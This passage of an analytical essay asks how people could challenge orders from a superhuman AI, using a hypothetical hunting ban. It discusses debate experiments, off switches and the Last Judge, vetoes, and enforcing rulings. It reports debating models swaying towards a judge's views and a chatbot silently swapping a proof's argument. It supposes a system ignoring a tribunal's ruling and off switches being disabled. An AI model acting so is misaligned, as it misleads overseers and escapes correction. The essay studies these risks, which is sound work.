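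Judges may reach a correct verdict and still have a distorted picture of the case. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can win honestly while choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them. The tribunal should therefore be able to ask its own questions and call its own witnesses. It should also hear the hunters directly, because the debate about the herd depended on the fact that they kill only males, which only they had known.

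## Do these methods work when the dispute is about values?

The skulls could settle the argument about the herd because both sides agreed on what the skulls would prove. Suppose all 90 turn out to be male, so the forecast fails and the herd is safe, but the system keeps its order on the ground that meat and a yearly gathering do not justify the animals' suffering. The hunters think they do. Both sides may now agree about every fact, so more evidence of this kind would not show which of them is right.

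Researchers face the same difficulty when they test oversight methods. Those who ran the debate experiments knew whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market, so they could count how many judges answered correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 judges side with the hunters before a debate and only 40 do afterwards. If the question were factual, an answer key would show whether the judges' accuracy had risen or fallen by 20 points. On a question of value, researchers can tell only that some judges changed their minds, which a good speech for the wrong side could have caused.

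It is also hard to know which judges to trust when there are no known correct answers to check their judgments against. Carro and colleagues found that people who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, so a tribunal deciding a factual dispute could give its confident members more weight. Nobody knows whether confident people are also better at judging what animals are owed, and they may only be more stubborn.

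### Facts and values in experiments on debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* dealt with COVID-19, a subject on which people's values clash, but its judges decided questions of fact. The researchers picked 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical of them. One claim they assessed was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The right answers came from scientific articles, and the AI debaters could cite sources. The judges assessed 70.1% of the claims correctly after a debate, and 60.0% after hearing a single AI adviser argue for a side chosen at random.

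When mainstream judges began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were still right. This gives the hunters some reason to want two opposed advisers for any factual part of their case. But if the question had been whether a government should make people wear masks, the judges would also have had to weigh illness against freedom, and nobody could have used a scientific article to check how well they did that.

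Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on values in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four AI models stuck to their answers when the wording changed. The models then debated each other before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the questions had no known answers, the researchers could not measure the judge's accuracy, so they measured which debaters won.

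Models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It seems at least as likely that the judge's prior beliefs influenced its verdicts and that the debaters shared those beliefs, perhaps because of similar training. A debater defending its own opinion would then usually have been defending the judge's as well. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge heard each question argued 24 times, and 84.5% of its verdicts on the same question went the same way, whoever was arguing. Coin tosses would have agreed about 58% of the time. The researchers themselves suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

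The models also tended to side with the judge. Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge disagreed with it, then let it choose which side to argue. It often switched to the judge's supposed opinion. An advocate with this habit might argue for a smaller hunt because the tribunal seemed to favour one, even though its clients wanted to keep the whole hunt.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on persuasion also involved values, since people rated their agreement with stances on British policy. The researchers measured how far people moved, but could not tell whether they had moved towards a better view. None of these studies gives a tribunal grounds to believe that debate improves moral judgement, and none shows that debate makes it worse.

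### Proofs that nobody has understood

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on reasoning that no human has followed. They write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Neither checking the proof nor relying on it requires understanding why it works.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard for computers even to approximate well.

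In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that people appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI and called its main construction "alien craziness". Aaronson was still fairly sure that it was a proof, because he and his colleagues know what the conjecture says and only need the computer to verify that it follows.

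Only about 42% of the main results in the release had the protection of a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative says that about half the results came out without full verification.

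Even a formal proof does not guarantee that the explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Without saying so, the chatbot replaced the argument with a correct one, based on (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

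Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point the paper claims a stronger bound than the related Lean code establishes, and at another the paper and the code use different arguments. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that a theorem is true and still lack a reliable account of why. The hunters' two-page summary could similarly misstate the reasoning behind the order, even if a computer had checked that reasoning.

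People must also read what a formal proof assumes. An AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős with an 18-page argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that one formal version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep result that nobody had added to Lean's library. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two other attempts to formalise the argument. One used placeholders for the missing result, which passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. The other assumed the two deepest results without proving them.

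Experts still want explanations of formal proofs. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that in late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly computers can solve certain problems, and published it with a formal proof. A group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis will verify and explain it. But if the formal statement accurately expresses the claim, others can believe the result before it is explained.

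Park thinks AI systems that do consequential reasoning should have to put their most important claims in a form that machines can check. Suppose the system did this for the hunt and reduced its four million steps to a formal proof from 12 premises. A computer could check the proof while the tribunal spent its time on the premises. If the proof needed all 12, the hunters could defeat it by refuting any one of them.

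One premise might be that suffering of this kind outweighs the loss of a custom. A computer could confirm that the order follows from this premise, but not that the premise is true. Park concedes that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly framed question. The hunters and the states might also disagree about what "ought" means in the claim that the hunt ought to stop, whereas mathematicians agree about what the Unique Games Conjecture means.

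### What could check a value judgement?

The tribunal could test a system for consistency without knowing the right answer, but a consistent system may still have the wrong priorities. In Carro and colleagues' dilemmas, the models put the law first whenever obeying it conflicted with keeping a promise. A model that always put the promise first would have been just as consistent, and a system that gave no weight to outsiders could also apply that rule consistently.

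The tribunal can still check whether the system applies its own principles correctly. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, distinguishes this ability from agreement with human attitudes. A model might give the same answers as most people but fail to construct a valid argument within an ethical theory, or to notice when a principle applies. Specialists can judge such an argument even if they reject the theory. For example, a philosopher who thinks utilitarianism is false can tell whether a utilitarian has forgotten to count somebody's suffering.

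Another possible check is whether systems built by different companies agree. Suppose five of them would all end the hunt. Researchers can measure how often the five make the same mistake on factual questions, and discount their agreement on those questions accordingly. They cannot do this for values, because they don't know which answers are mistakes. The models that put the law above promises came from three companies. They may have agreed because the law does matter more, or because no company wants to sell a product that recommends breaking it. Agreement would be stronger evidence if one system had learned mainly from the writings of hunting peoples. Disagreement would also be useful, because it would suggest that the order depends on the developers' choices.

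The tribunal might instead rely on its own members' views after they have heard both sides and had time to reflect. But their conclusions could depend on arbitrary details of the procedure. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments took turns, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second in all but one of the pairings. If people did the same, the tribunal's considered verdict would depend on the order of speakers. As with factual debates, other panels could hear the speakers in the opposite order. If the panels agreed, the speaking order would not explain the result, though a shared prejudice still might.

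The states could also argue that the hunters' grandchildren will be glad the hunt ended. But people often come to approve of whatever they grew up with, so the tribunal would also have to ask what the grandchildren would think if the hunt continued.

| If the hunt ends, the grandchildren | If it continues, the grandchildren | What their approval is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the ban | Wish someone had banned it | Evidence for the ban |
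| Approve of the ban | Approve of the hunt | Very little, since they approve either way |
| Regret the ban | Approve of the hunt | Evidence against the ban |

The tribunal could use the people on the next coast, who may go on hunting, as a comparison, but it would have to wait decades for the answer. The system could predict the answer today, but the hunters would then have to trust the system about the matter in dispute.

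Moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees could provide a rough answer key. As a test, the tribunal could have the system argue that a hospital may experiment on patients without telling them. If the system persuaded a third of the judges, the tribunal would know that they needed more protection from persuasion. But good results on such questions would be little evidence of how the judges would do on hard ones, and people have sometimes agreed almost universally on something terrible.

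### Taking a moral claim on trust

If nothing can check the order, the hunters might still accept it on the system's word, as people accept a mathematical result because a computer has checked it. Many philosophers think moral claims are different. Alison Hills imagines that Eleanor, who enjoys meat, begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong and asks a reliable friend instead of thinking it through. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. This seems odd, though taking her friend's word that the meat had gone off would not.

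Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases, such as fish or leather. Hills thinks people need this understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. A hunter who gave up the hunt because of the system's answer could give her grandchildren no other reason for stopping.

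The philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why, if there are moral facts and some people know more of them, the rest shouldn't defer to those people as they defer to doctors. Part of her answer is that moral experts are harder to identify. Someone who cannot forecast the weather can still find out who is good at it by checking forecasts against the weather that follows. People have no similar independent check for morality, so they must use their own moral judgement to decide whose moral judgement is good.

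The same difference weakens a comparison that Lu (2026) makes in *Meta-ethics and AI*. Lu suggests that people might credit an AI with an ethics of its own for the same kinds of reasons that led them to credit AlphaGo with insight into Go. AlphaGo found new strategies, which professional players began to study and adopt. But those players had watched it beat the best of them, and if an AI offered a new moral idea, people would have no such result to judge it by.

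Defenders of moral deference reply that people regularly take moral advice, often wisely. A hunter who loves the hunt may know that she is a poor judge of it and ask a fair-minded friend. David Enoch argues that refusing to defer can be wrong when a mistake would harm other people. Suppose the hunter is right about such questions 70% of the time and knows that her friend is right 90% of the time. In 100 decisions, she would make 30 mistakes by trusting herself and 10 by trusting her friend. If others bear the harm, as the animals do here, her wish to understand seems a poor reason for the 20 extra mistakes.

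Enoch's argument is good, but it applies only if the hunter knows that her adviser is more reliable, and McGrath argues that this is hard to know. She could get some evidence from claims she has come to understand. People sometimes reject a friend's moral advice at 20 and see at 40 that it was right, which gives them reason to listen to that friend about other things. The hunters could ask the system for 20 moral claims they now reject but could learn to assess, and study the case for and against each. If they came to accept 18, they would have some reason to take the next one on trust. They would have much less reason if no human could ever understand the next claim, because the 20 they tested were all claims that humans could learn to assess.

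### Is lasting dissent evidence?

Suppose the hunters study the system's case, accept all its facts, hear the best arguments on both sides, and still think the order is wrong. How much their disagreement matters depends partly on what moral claims are about and whether any are true, which are questions in metaethics.

| View | What would make the order wrong | What the hunters' lasting dissent would indicate |
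|---|---|---|
| Values depend on people's attitudes | Informed people would reject it | That informed people may reject it, since these people are informed and do |
| Values are objective | A moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | Something only if the hunters are better than chance at detecting such facts |
| Values are relative to a community | It breaks that community's standards | That it is wrong by the hunters' standards, though perhaps right by the states' |
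| Moral claims express attitudes and describe nothing | Nothing, in the sense of a fact that could prove it wrong | A conflict that neither side can end by citing facts |
| No moral claim is true | Nothing | No moral error, but the system's claim that the hunt is wrong is false too |

Lu warns that philosophers developed such views with humans in mind, and that the views may need substantial revision before they apply to AI. For example, if right and wrong depend on a community's standards, as relativism holds, somebody has to decide which community a superhuman AI belongs to, or whether it is a community by itself.

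A tribunal must rule before philosophers agree, but it can still give dissent some weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that it starts by giving the order a 10% chance of being wrong. If values depend on attitudes, the hunters' lasting dissent might raise this to 40%. If values are objective and the hunters have no special insight, it would stay at 10%. If the tribunal finds both views equally plausible, and thinks dissent is equally likely under either, it should put the chance at 25%. The states would need to be nearly certain that values are objective before they could ignore the hunters on this ground.

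The system's builders would find it awkward to argue that values are objective, because they built it to work out what people would want. Once a citizen of a funding state knows the facts and has heard the arguments, he is a little closer to the better-informed self whose wishes the system is meant to predict. If his wishes have not moved closer to the prediction, that is some evidence that the prediction is wrong, though weak evidence if the prediction assumes he knows far more than he could learn in a year.

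The hunters' dissent does not count even that much, because it isn't evidence of what the citizens would want. The system could be entirely right by the standard its builders chose even if every hunter rejected its order for good reasons. This seems a better argument against extrapolating from the citizens' values alone than any the hunters could draw from metaethics.

Lasting dissent, like a bare objection, is weaker evidence when it comes from people who would defend the hunt regardless. The tribunal would learn more from former hunters who had moved to the city, or from citizens who disliked the hunt but still opposed the order.

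### Acceptance in small steps

People might take small steps to reach a conclusion they cannot now understand. The hunters would learn an idea slightly beyond their present views and decide whether to accept it. Those who did would find the next idea easier to understand. Each step would be one of Yudkowsky's short distances. After 20 steps, some hunters might accept a conclusion that would have meant nothing to them at the start.

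Education often works like this. A child who can only count cannot judge calculus, but she can learn addition, then fractions, then algebra, and see at each stage that the new idea helps with problems she already had. If the system's reasons were good and people could learn them, this might be the fairest way to help the hunters understand them, because at every stage people who understood the question would have agreed to go on.

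In mathematics, if the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is as certain after 1.2 million lines as after one. Moral persuasion has no such guarantee. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of being an improvement, the chance that all of them are is only 36%. People might still feel as sure of the last step as they did of the first.

Small steps can also lead from the same starting point to opposite conclusions. Suppose the hunters agree that it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun. One teacher asks whether the animal suffers less if somebody eats it afterwards. The hunters decide that it doesn't, so hurting animals for food is also wrong if other food is available. Then they consider suffering that humans don't cause, and conclude that people ought to rid the wild of predators. Another teacher asks why hurting animals for fun is wrong. The hunters decide that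 it is wrong because it makes people cruel, so there is no harm in suffering that nobody sees, and they end up approving of any slaughterhouse that keeps the suffering out of sight. Many people would find every step in either argument at least tempting.

Whoever chooses the steps therefore has great influence over what people conclude. If each of 20 steps offered two acceptable ideas, there would be more than a million possible routes. A superhuman system might know in advance where each one led. It could then choose a conclusion and find a route to it without lying.

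The people who arrive may not notice if their views have drifted, because each group judges only the step in front of it, like the hunters who divided up the four million sentences. It would help if people who had taken a step had to explain it to some who hadn't, including what they used to think and why they gave it up. An adult can usually tell a child why the child's answer is wrong, but someone whose views have merely drifted may only be able to say that her old opinion now seems strange to her.

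The hunters could test the method before they relied on it. They could choose 20 people by lot and split them into two groups, one taught by the system and the other by an equally skilful AI arguing that the hunt should continue. If both groups came to think that the hunt should end, the hunters would have some reason to believe that the arguments had led them to that view. If each group came to agree with its teacher, its members' approval of every step would be evidence of how well the teacher could persuade, and the hunters would know no more about whether the hunt should end.

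## What should a challenge be able to stop or change?

The tribunal may be unable to confirm or dismiss the hunters' objection. Its powers then determine what happens to the order, and powers that better protect the hunters when their objection is right tend to do more harm when it is wrong.

| Effect of the challenge | What it protects | Cost if the hunters are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reply | Their chance to be heard | The time spent on the reply |
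| Reconsideration | Them, from mistakes the system will correct once someone points them out | A second decision, and some delay |
| Suspension | Their way of life until the tribunal rules | The animals they kill in the meantime |
| Veto | Them, from any order they reject | Everything the order would have achieved |
| Exemption | Them, without changing the rule for others | Continuing harm to whoever the order protects |
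| Reopening the settlement | Everyone harmed by a faulty extrapolation base or procedure | Doubt about every decision based on the settlement |

A recorded reply is worth little by itself, because a superhuman system can always produce one. It would be worth more if the tribunal kept a public register of replies, so that a community on another coast could find out if the system had given it the opposite reply.

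Reconsideration has a similar weakness, since a system that reviews the same facts will probably reach the same conclusion. The tribunal should therefore specify what must change, for example by requiring the system to use the figure of 90 animals instead of 900.

In law, a challenge has suspensive effect if nobody may carry out the decision while the challenge is pending. Without suspensive effect, the hunters could win their case after most families had sold their boats and moved away. But if the order is right, suspending it means that 90 animals are wrongly killed each year until the tribunal rules. The tribunal could divide the risk by letting the hunters kill 30 animals a year in the meantime.

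Exemption works well when an order protects only the people who object to it, such as an order to wear life jackets. The order against the hunt protects animals, and exempt hunters would keep hunting them. Yudkowsky objects to making individual freedom the starting rule for everybody. He argues that a system that decides collectively can later choose to let individuals go their own way, but a system that starts from separate individual wishes cannot change how those individuals may affect one another. His objection is weaker against a single exemption, which a tribunal could withdraw.

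Reopening the settlement is the only full remedy when the fault lies in the extrapolation base or in the rule for combining wishes. It is also the most disruptive remedy, because people will have built their lives around the system's earlier decisions. The tribunal could limit the disruption by applying the new settlement only to future orders and orders already under challenge.

### The Last Judge

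The remedies in the table apply after the system has started giving orders. Yudkowsky also considers a check on the whole outcome before the AI starts. The programmers would choose a tolerant and broad-minded person as the Last Judge, who would look at what the extrapolation leads to and return a single bit, 1 to let the AI go ahead or 0 to stop it.

The judge can refuse the outcome but can't ask for changes to it. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thinks that anyone who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world, whereas anyone may refuse to take part. He also thinks that refusing at this stage would leave humanity no worse off than before. That seems too optimistic by his own account, because a refusal would use up time that he thinks is short. He expects some careless developer to destroy the world if nobody builds a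 safe AI first.

Repeated refusals can also turn a power to stop the system into a power to choose what it does. If the programmers keep returning with new designs until the judge accepts one, the judge is in effect choosing among them. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He would be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, which would be 4 bits. A tribunal that could keep rejecting the system's orders until it got one it liked would also, in effect, be choosing the order.

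Yudkowsky's main worry is that a Last Judge would give the past a veto over the future. The judge would be like someone from 1800 deciding whether America in 2000 should exist. This person would see marriages between black and white people, federal law overriding the wishes of whites in each state, and scantily clad dancers on television. Because the judge can only approve or reject the whole future, an abolitionist could not accept the end of slavery and reject the rest. Yudkowsky suggests that people today might be just as shocked by a future that had abandoned private property, or moved everyone's mind into a computer whether they liked it or not.

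If every good future contains something horrifying, the judge's horror is no evidence that a future is bad. But some futures would be horrifying because the extrapolation had gone wrong. In Yudkowsky's hardest example, a future civilisation respects individual wishes so strictly that it stops guiding infants towards becoming ordinary people, because six-month-olds have no wish to become them. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the learned philosophy that justifies the policy, and must decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he admits he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right would have only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

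Yudkowsky does not commit to having a Last Judge. He thinks a better theory of safe AI would show whether one is necessary, and he warns that setting one up safely would be difficult. One difficulty is that the judge would depend on the AI for a picture of the future. If that picture showed contented grandchildren but left out the vanished hunt, the judge might approve it even though nothing in it was false.

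Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of humanity might vote, through their extrapolated wishes, to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he would expect to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He says the most anyone can do is appoint a Last Judge with an off switch. People in a minority would therefore depend heavily on this one person. But the hunters could not call on the Judge, who would look only once, before the system had given them any orders, and would not owe them a hearing.

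### Slow to say yes, quick to heed no

Early in the same paper, Yudkowsky offers a more general protection. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes', and listen carefully for 'no'". It would need a great deal of agreement to steer humanity towards one narrow kind of future, and much less to rule one out. Countering an agreement should also be easier than creating one. His discounting of incomprehensible commands is one application of this rule.

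The "no" in this rule comes from people's extrapolated selves, and the system has not extrapolated the hunters, so they may not benefit from a rule that seems to favour people who object. It is also often unclear which side counts as the "no", as when the hunters object to an order that bans their hunt. A tribunal could settle this by treating any change to an existing practice as the "yes" that needs more support. That would help the hunters, but it would also have helped slave owners in 1800.

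A few pages later, Yudkowsky withdraws the rule from the initial design. He had confused the procedure that starts the process with a world people might like to live in. If large changes required that much agreement, people would be largely stuck with the programmers' first attempt and its mistakes. He would accept compromise as a requirement for making rules, but not for changing how people make them. Outsiders cannot count on the rule, because he allows only that it might still appear in the initial design if it didn't cause this kind of inertia.

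His reason for withdrawing it is a useful warning to a tribunal. Suppose the hunters ask to join the extrapolation base and citizens of the funding states object. If the tribunal readily upheld every objection, the citizens could keep the hunters out. The tribunal should readily stop the system from acting on people, but be much more reluctant to block attempts to correct it.

### Why an off switch cannot replace a good target

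Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that such a judge would not remove the urgent need to work out what an AI should aim at. He discusses versions of the proposal that give the off switch to somebody's extrapolated self. He describes three simple ways in which this could fail:

- The switch does not work when the judge needs it.
- Reckless people remove it because nobody has found a flaw in their goal and they are sure it is correct.
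- Sensible people disable it after it has blocked several launches. They suspect a fault in the switch, and they are afraid that a rival will launch something worse.

The third case is the most worrying for anyone designing a right of challenge, because nobody in it is foolish or malicious. When a check keeps blocking a project, it is hard to tell whether the check is broken or the project is bad, and people under pressure to launch are likely to conclude that the check is broken.

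Cederborg then argues that even a working switch may not help. In the example, designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so the procedure starts from something that resembles Steve but isn't him. The resulting mind is clever enough to realise that it did not come from a human. This makes it uneasy about interfering with anything humans have begun, so it approves the launch of a terrible AI. The real Steve doesn't object because he hasn't noticed the flaw. The AI has no reason to object either, since its goal comes from the flawed definitions.

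The details are contrived, and Cederborg presents them as only one failure among many. His more convincing general point is that if the designers make the same mistake in defining both the goal and the judge, the judge may be unable to see it, just as an AI advocate may share the blind spots of the system it examines. Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it may not prevent this, because, as he points out, the requirement would favour minds that approve of any procedure that leads to themselves.

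A Last Judge could even make things worse for people with no influence over the goal. Cederborg imagines Bill, one person among billions, and a project whose goal is bad for him. If the judge rejects every launch that fails for technical reasons, the designers can keep trying until they succeed in launching an AI that pursues that goal. The judge might also make them careless about the goal, just as drivers might be careless if they believed that a seat belt prevents every injury. But Cederborg does not oppose off switches, and thinks one might well help Bill if the goal already gave him some influence.

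An ordinary human judge would avoid the problems of extrapolation but would have the same trouble as a person from 1800. Either way, the hunters would do best to challenge the extrapolation base and the rule for combining wishes while these are still proposals. They could understand both, and the states would not yet have anything to switch off.

### A say over preferences about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, also from 2023, Cederborg proposes a protection that would work inside the settlement. (CEV is short for coherent extrapolated volition.) The AI would take a preference about Steve into account only if one of two conditions held:

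- The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same would apply to everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Under the parliamentary model, a few fanatics who wanted to torture everybody else could use that wish to extract concessions. Cederborg's rule would keep the wish out of the negotiations, because it shows no concern for the victims and they would not approve of it.

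Under this rule, Steve controls which wishes about him may count, but he can't veto an outcome. If the AI builds a dam that spoils his view, and nobody's reason for wanting the dam concerns Steve, the rule does not help him. Because no one gets a veto, billions of people could have this influence at once without blocking one another.

The rule covers only people in the extrapolation base, so it would not cover the hunters unless the states extended it to everyone the settlement binds. It would then exclude a citizen's wish to see the hunters suffer for their cruelty. His wish that the animals suffer less would still count because it is about animals, and it might be enough to support the order.

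The first condition is also too generous. A citizen may want the hunters to give up the hunt for their own good, because the sea is dangerous and their children could have better jobs. This counts as concern for the hunters' well-being, so the system could act on it without their approval, even though many of them would resent the meddling. If the states required the hunters' approval for such wishes too, they would have to decide whether it must come from the hunters themselves or from extrapolated versions of them. Cederborg sets this problem aside by assuming that everyone has a delegate who represents them perfectly. He regards the influence as necessary for a safe design but does not claim that it is enough.

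### When any objector could block everything

A veto would give the hunters much stronger protection, but other people would want one too. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of vetoing a particular settlement, the chance that nobody would veto it would be about 1 in 3,000.

If each person can veto the whole project, two people could be enough to make agreement impossible. A citizen might reject any AI that tolerates the hunt, while a hunter rejects any AI that forbids it. Their vetoes would leave the world as it is, which favors whichever of them is happier with it.

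Vetoes can also make a reckless launch more likely. In the discussion under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines that launching a powerful AI requires a UN Security Council resolution, which any of five states can veto. All five currently agree on a design but want to study it longer. If a new political movement took power in one of them, it could block the launch until it controlled all five. The present governments might therefore launch immediately rather than risk losing the chance permanently.

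One way to keep a strong power to say no without giving it to every individual is to require approval from more than a bare majority of several judges. In the following example, the judges decide independently, and each approves a good settlement 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a good settlement | Chance of approving a bad one |
|---|---|---|
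| 1 of 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 38.7% | 0.002% |

Requiring seven votes out of nine is better in both respects than a single Last Judge. Requiring all nine would block most good settlements. The advantage of the seven-vote rule shrinks if the judges share prejudices, which is another reason the states should not choose all of the judges.

Suspensions also need limits. If one person in a million challenged the system each year, there would be about 8,000 challenges. If each stopped the system's work for 30 days and the tribunal heard them one after another, a single year's challenges would take about 657 years. A challenge should therefore suspend only the order it concerns, and the tribunal should hear similar challenges together. It could renew a suspension only if the challengers had found something that deserved further study.

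It would also be reasonable to give people a stronger power when using it would harm fewer others. The hunters could veto an order that protects only themselves, such as the one about life jackets. For an order that protects animals or other people, they would be entitled to a suspension and a hearing.

### Who should hear the challenge?

People often want a human to review a machine's decision. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that this can make matters worse. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 has found that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

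*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that Green and Chen found that people who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that Balakrishnan and others found that people tend to blend their own judgement with the algorithm's, relying on it too much when they know something useful and too little when they don't.

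Human review can still protect people from a bad system's errors. Psyche describes MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015 it labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent, and about 85% of these accusations were false. When humans worked with the system, about 44% were false, which is still terrible but roughly half the rate. *Man and machine* also reports that some judges do better than the algorithm that advises them.

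Whether review helps depends on how good the system is compared with the reviewers. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time and always replace the system's decision with their own. The final decisions would then be wrong in 20 cases out of 100, which is an improvement if the system was wrong in 85 of them but makes things worse if it was wrong in only one.

The tribunal should therefore replace the system's decision with its own only on points it can check better than the system can, such as whether the hunters kill 90 animals or 900. On other points, it could suspend the order or send it back with instructions. These studies mostly concern predictions that researchers could later score, so they are weaker evidence about a dispute over values, where the hunters may deny that the system is the more accurate judge.

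A panel of AIs might follow the argument better, but it could share the system's blind spots, and the hunters might see it as part of the same system. On a mixed panel, AIs from different developers could search for errors and explain them, while the human members would decide whether they could check each point and what to do about the order if they could not. The humans should record their own view before they hear what the AIs recommend, so that the tribunal can later find out whether the humans or the AIs improved its decisions.

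The tribunal will hear an unrepresentative selection of cases, whoever sits on it. Psyche points out that richer families are better able to appeal against a low exam grade, and that nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. Individual appeals could therefore make an unfair system less fair. Likewise, citizens of the funding states will not complain about mistakes in their own favour. Psyche proposes auditing the whole system instead of relying on individual complaints. The hunters need both audits and individual appeals, because an audit of average performance could easily miss 4,000 people. If they won their appeal, the tribunal should also examine similar orders against peoples who had not complained.

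Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sets out what would make such a review genuine. He is concerned with legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is whether people believe that those in power exercise it rightfully. He thinks they need a "credible second look", with the following features:

- People know that they can complain, can do so easily, and get help if they need it.
- An impartial forum reviews the decision by a published deadline, and a failure to answer does not count as a refusal.
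- The company or agency under review cannot decide which cases the forum hears.
- Reviewers have a guaranteed right to the records they need, including material about the model itself.
- The forum must respond to substantial points and explain its decision in terms of publicly stated rules.
- It can reverse decisions and compensate people, and a public register shows which appeals led to changes in the rules.

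The hunters' tribunal could have all these features, although it might be unable to explain decisions where the system's reasoning becomes incomprehensible. When nobody can explain an individual decision, Abiri accepts substitutes such as published principles and a short letter giving the main reasons. But his standard concerns what people come to believe, and a very persuasive system could make them believe in a worthless tribunal. He warns against appeals that are only for show, and one of his tests is whether people can challenge decisions and sometimes win. The hunters could check this in the register.

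### Enforcing a ruling against a more capable system

If the tribunal cancels the order, somebody has to make the system comply. This is fairly simple while the system depends on people. The funding states would need patrol boats to stop the hunt, and the tribunal could order their captains to stay in port. A system that ran the boats itself might ignore the ruling or find another way to end the hunt, such as driving the herd beyond the hunters' reach.

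Yudkowsky expects that the programmers will at some point make their last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion", and that they will have no special role after that. A tribunal would have no special role then either, unless the AI gave it one. The AI would itself search for outcomes that people would regret, but this would not help the hunters, because the AI does not count their wishes. A tribunal that ruled in their favour could therefore only ask the AI to comply.

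The ruling therefore has to come while the system still needs human cooperation. It also matters whether the system may proceed by default. Under an ordinary suspension, it may proceed until someone stops it, so a broken switch or a bribed official lets it continue. Under a rule of permission, it cannot proceed until the tribunal releases something it needs, such as money, computing power or the boats. The Last Judge works this way, because the judge has to say yes before the AI can start. A rule of permission would not stop a system that could get those things elsewhere, which is another reason to settle challenges early.

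The states could apply the order in stages. The system might first get permission to stop the hunt in one bay for one season, then along the whole coast for a year, and later permanently. At each stage, the tribunal would compare the results with the system's forecasts. More animals would die during the delay if the order was right, but the hunters would have lost just one season in one bay if it was wrong.

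Permission matters most for steps whose effects nobody could reverse, such as the loss of the hunters' language or, if the system was right about the danger, the extinction of the herd. The strictest rule should cover steps that weaken the tribunal, such as giving the system control of its own power supply or of the boats. A mistake about the hunt would harm 4,000 people and some animals, but a mistake about those steps would leave nobody able to correct later mistakes.

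### Challenging developers' rules today

AI companies already write down values for their models to follow. Anthropic's "constitutional AI", for example, uses a written set of rules to steer a model. Abiri argues that such documents affect what people around the world can say and find out, although companies write them without authority from any political community.

People outside a company can criticise its document in public, write to the company, or ask legislators and regulators to intervene. These amount to a right of challenge only if somebody with the power to change the document has to reconsider it. European rights to contest automated decisions or have them explained don't cover such challenges, because they apply to particular decisions about a person, whereas an outsider may object to the rules that shape millions of conversations.

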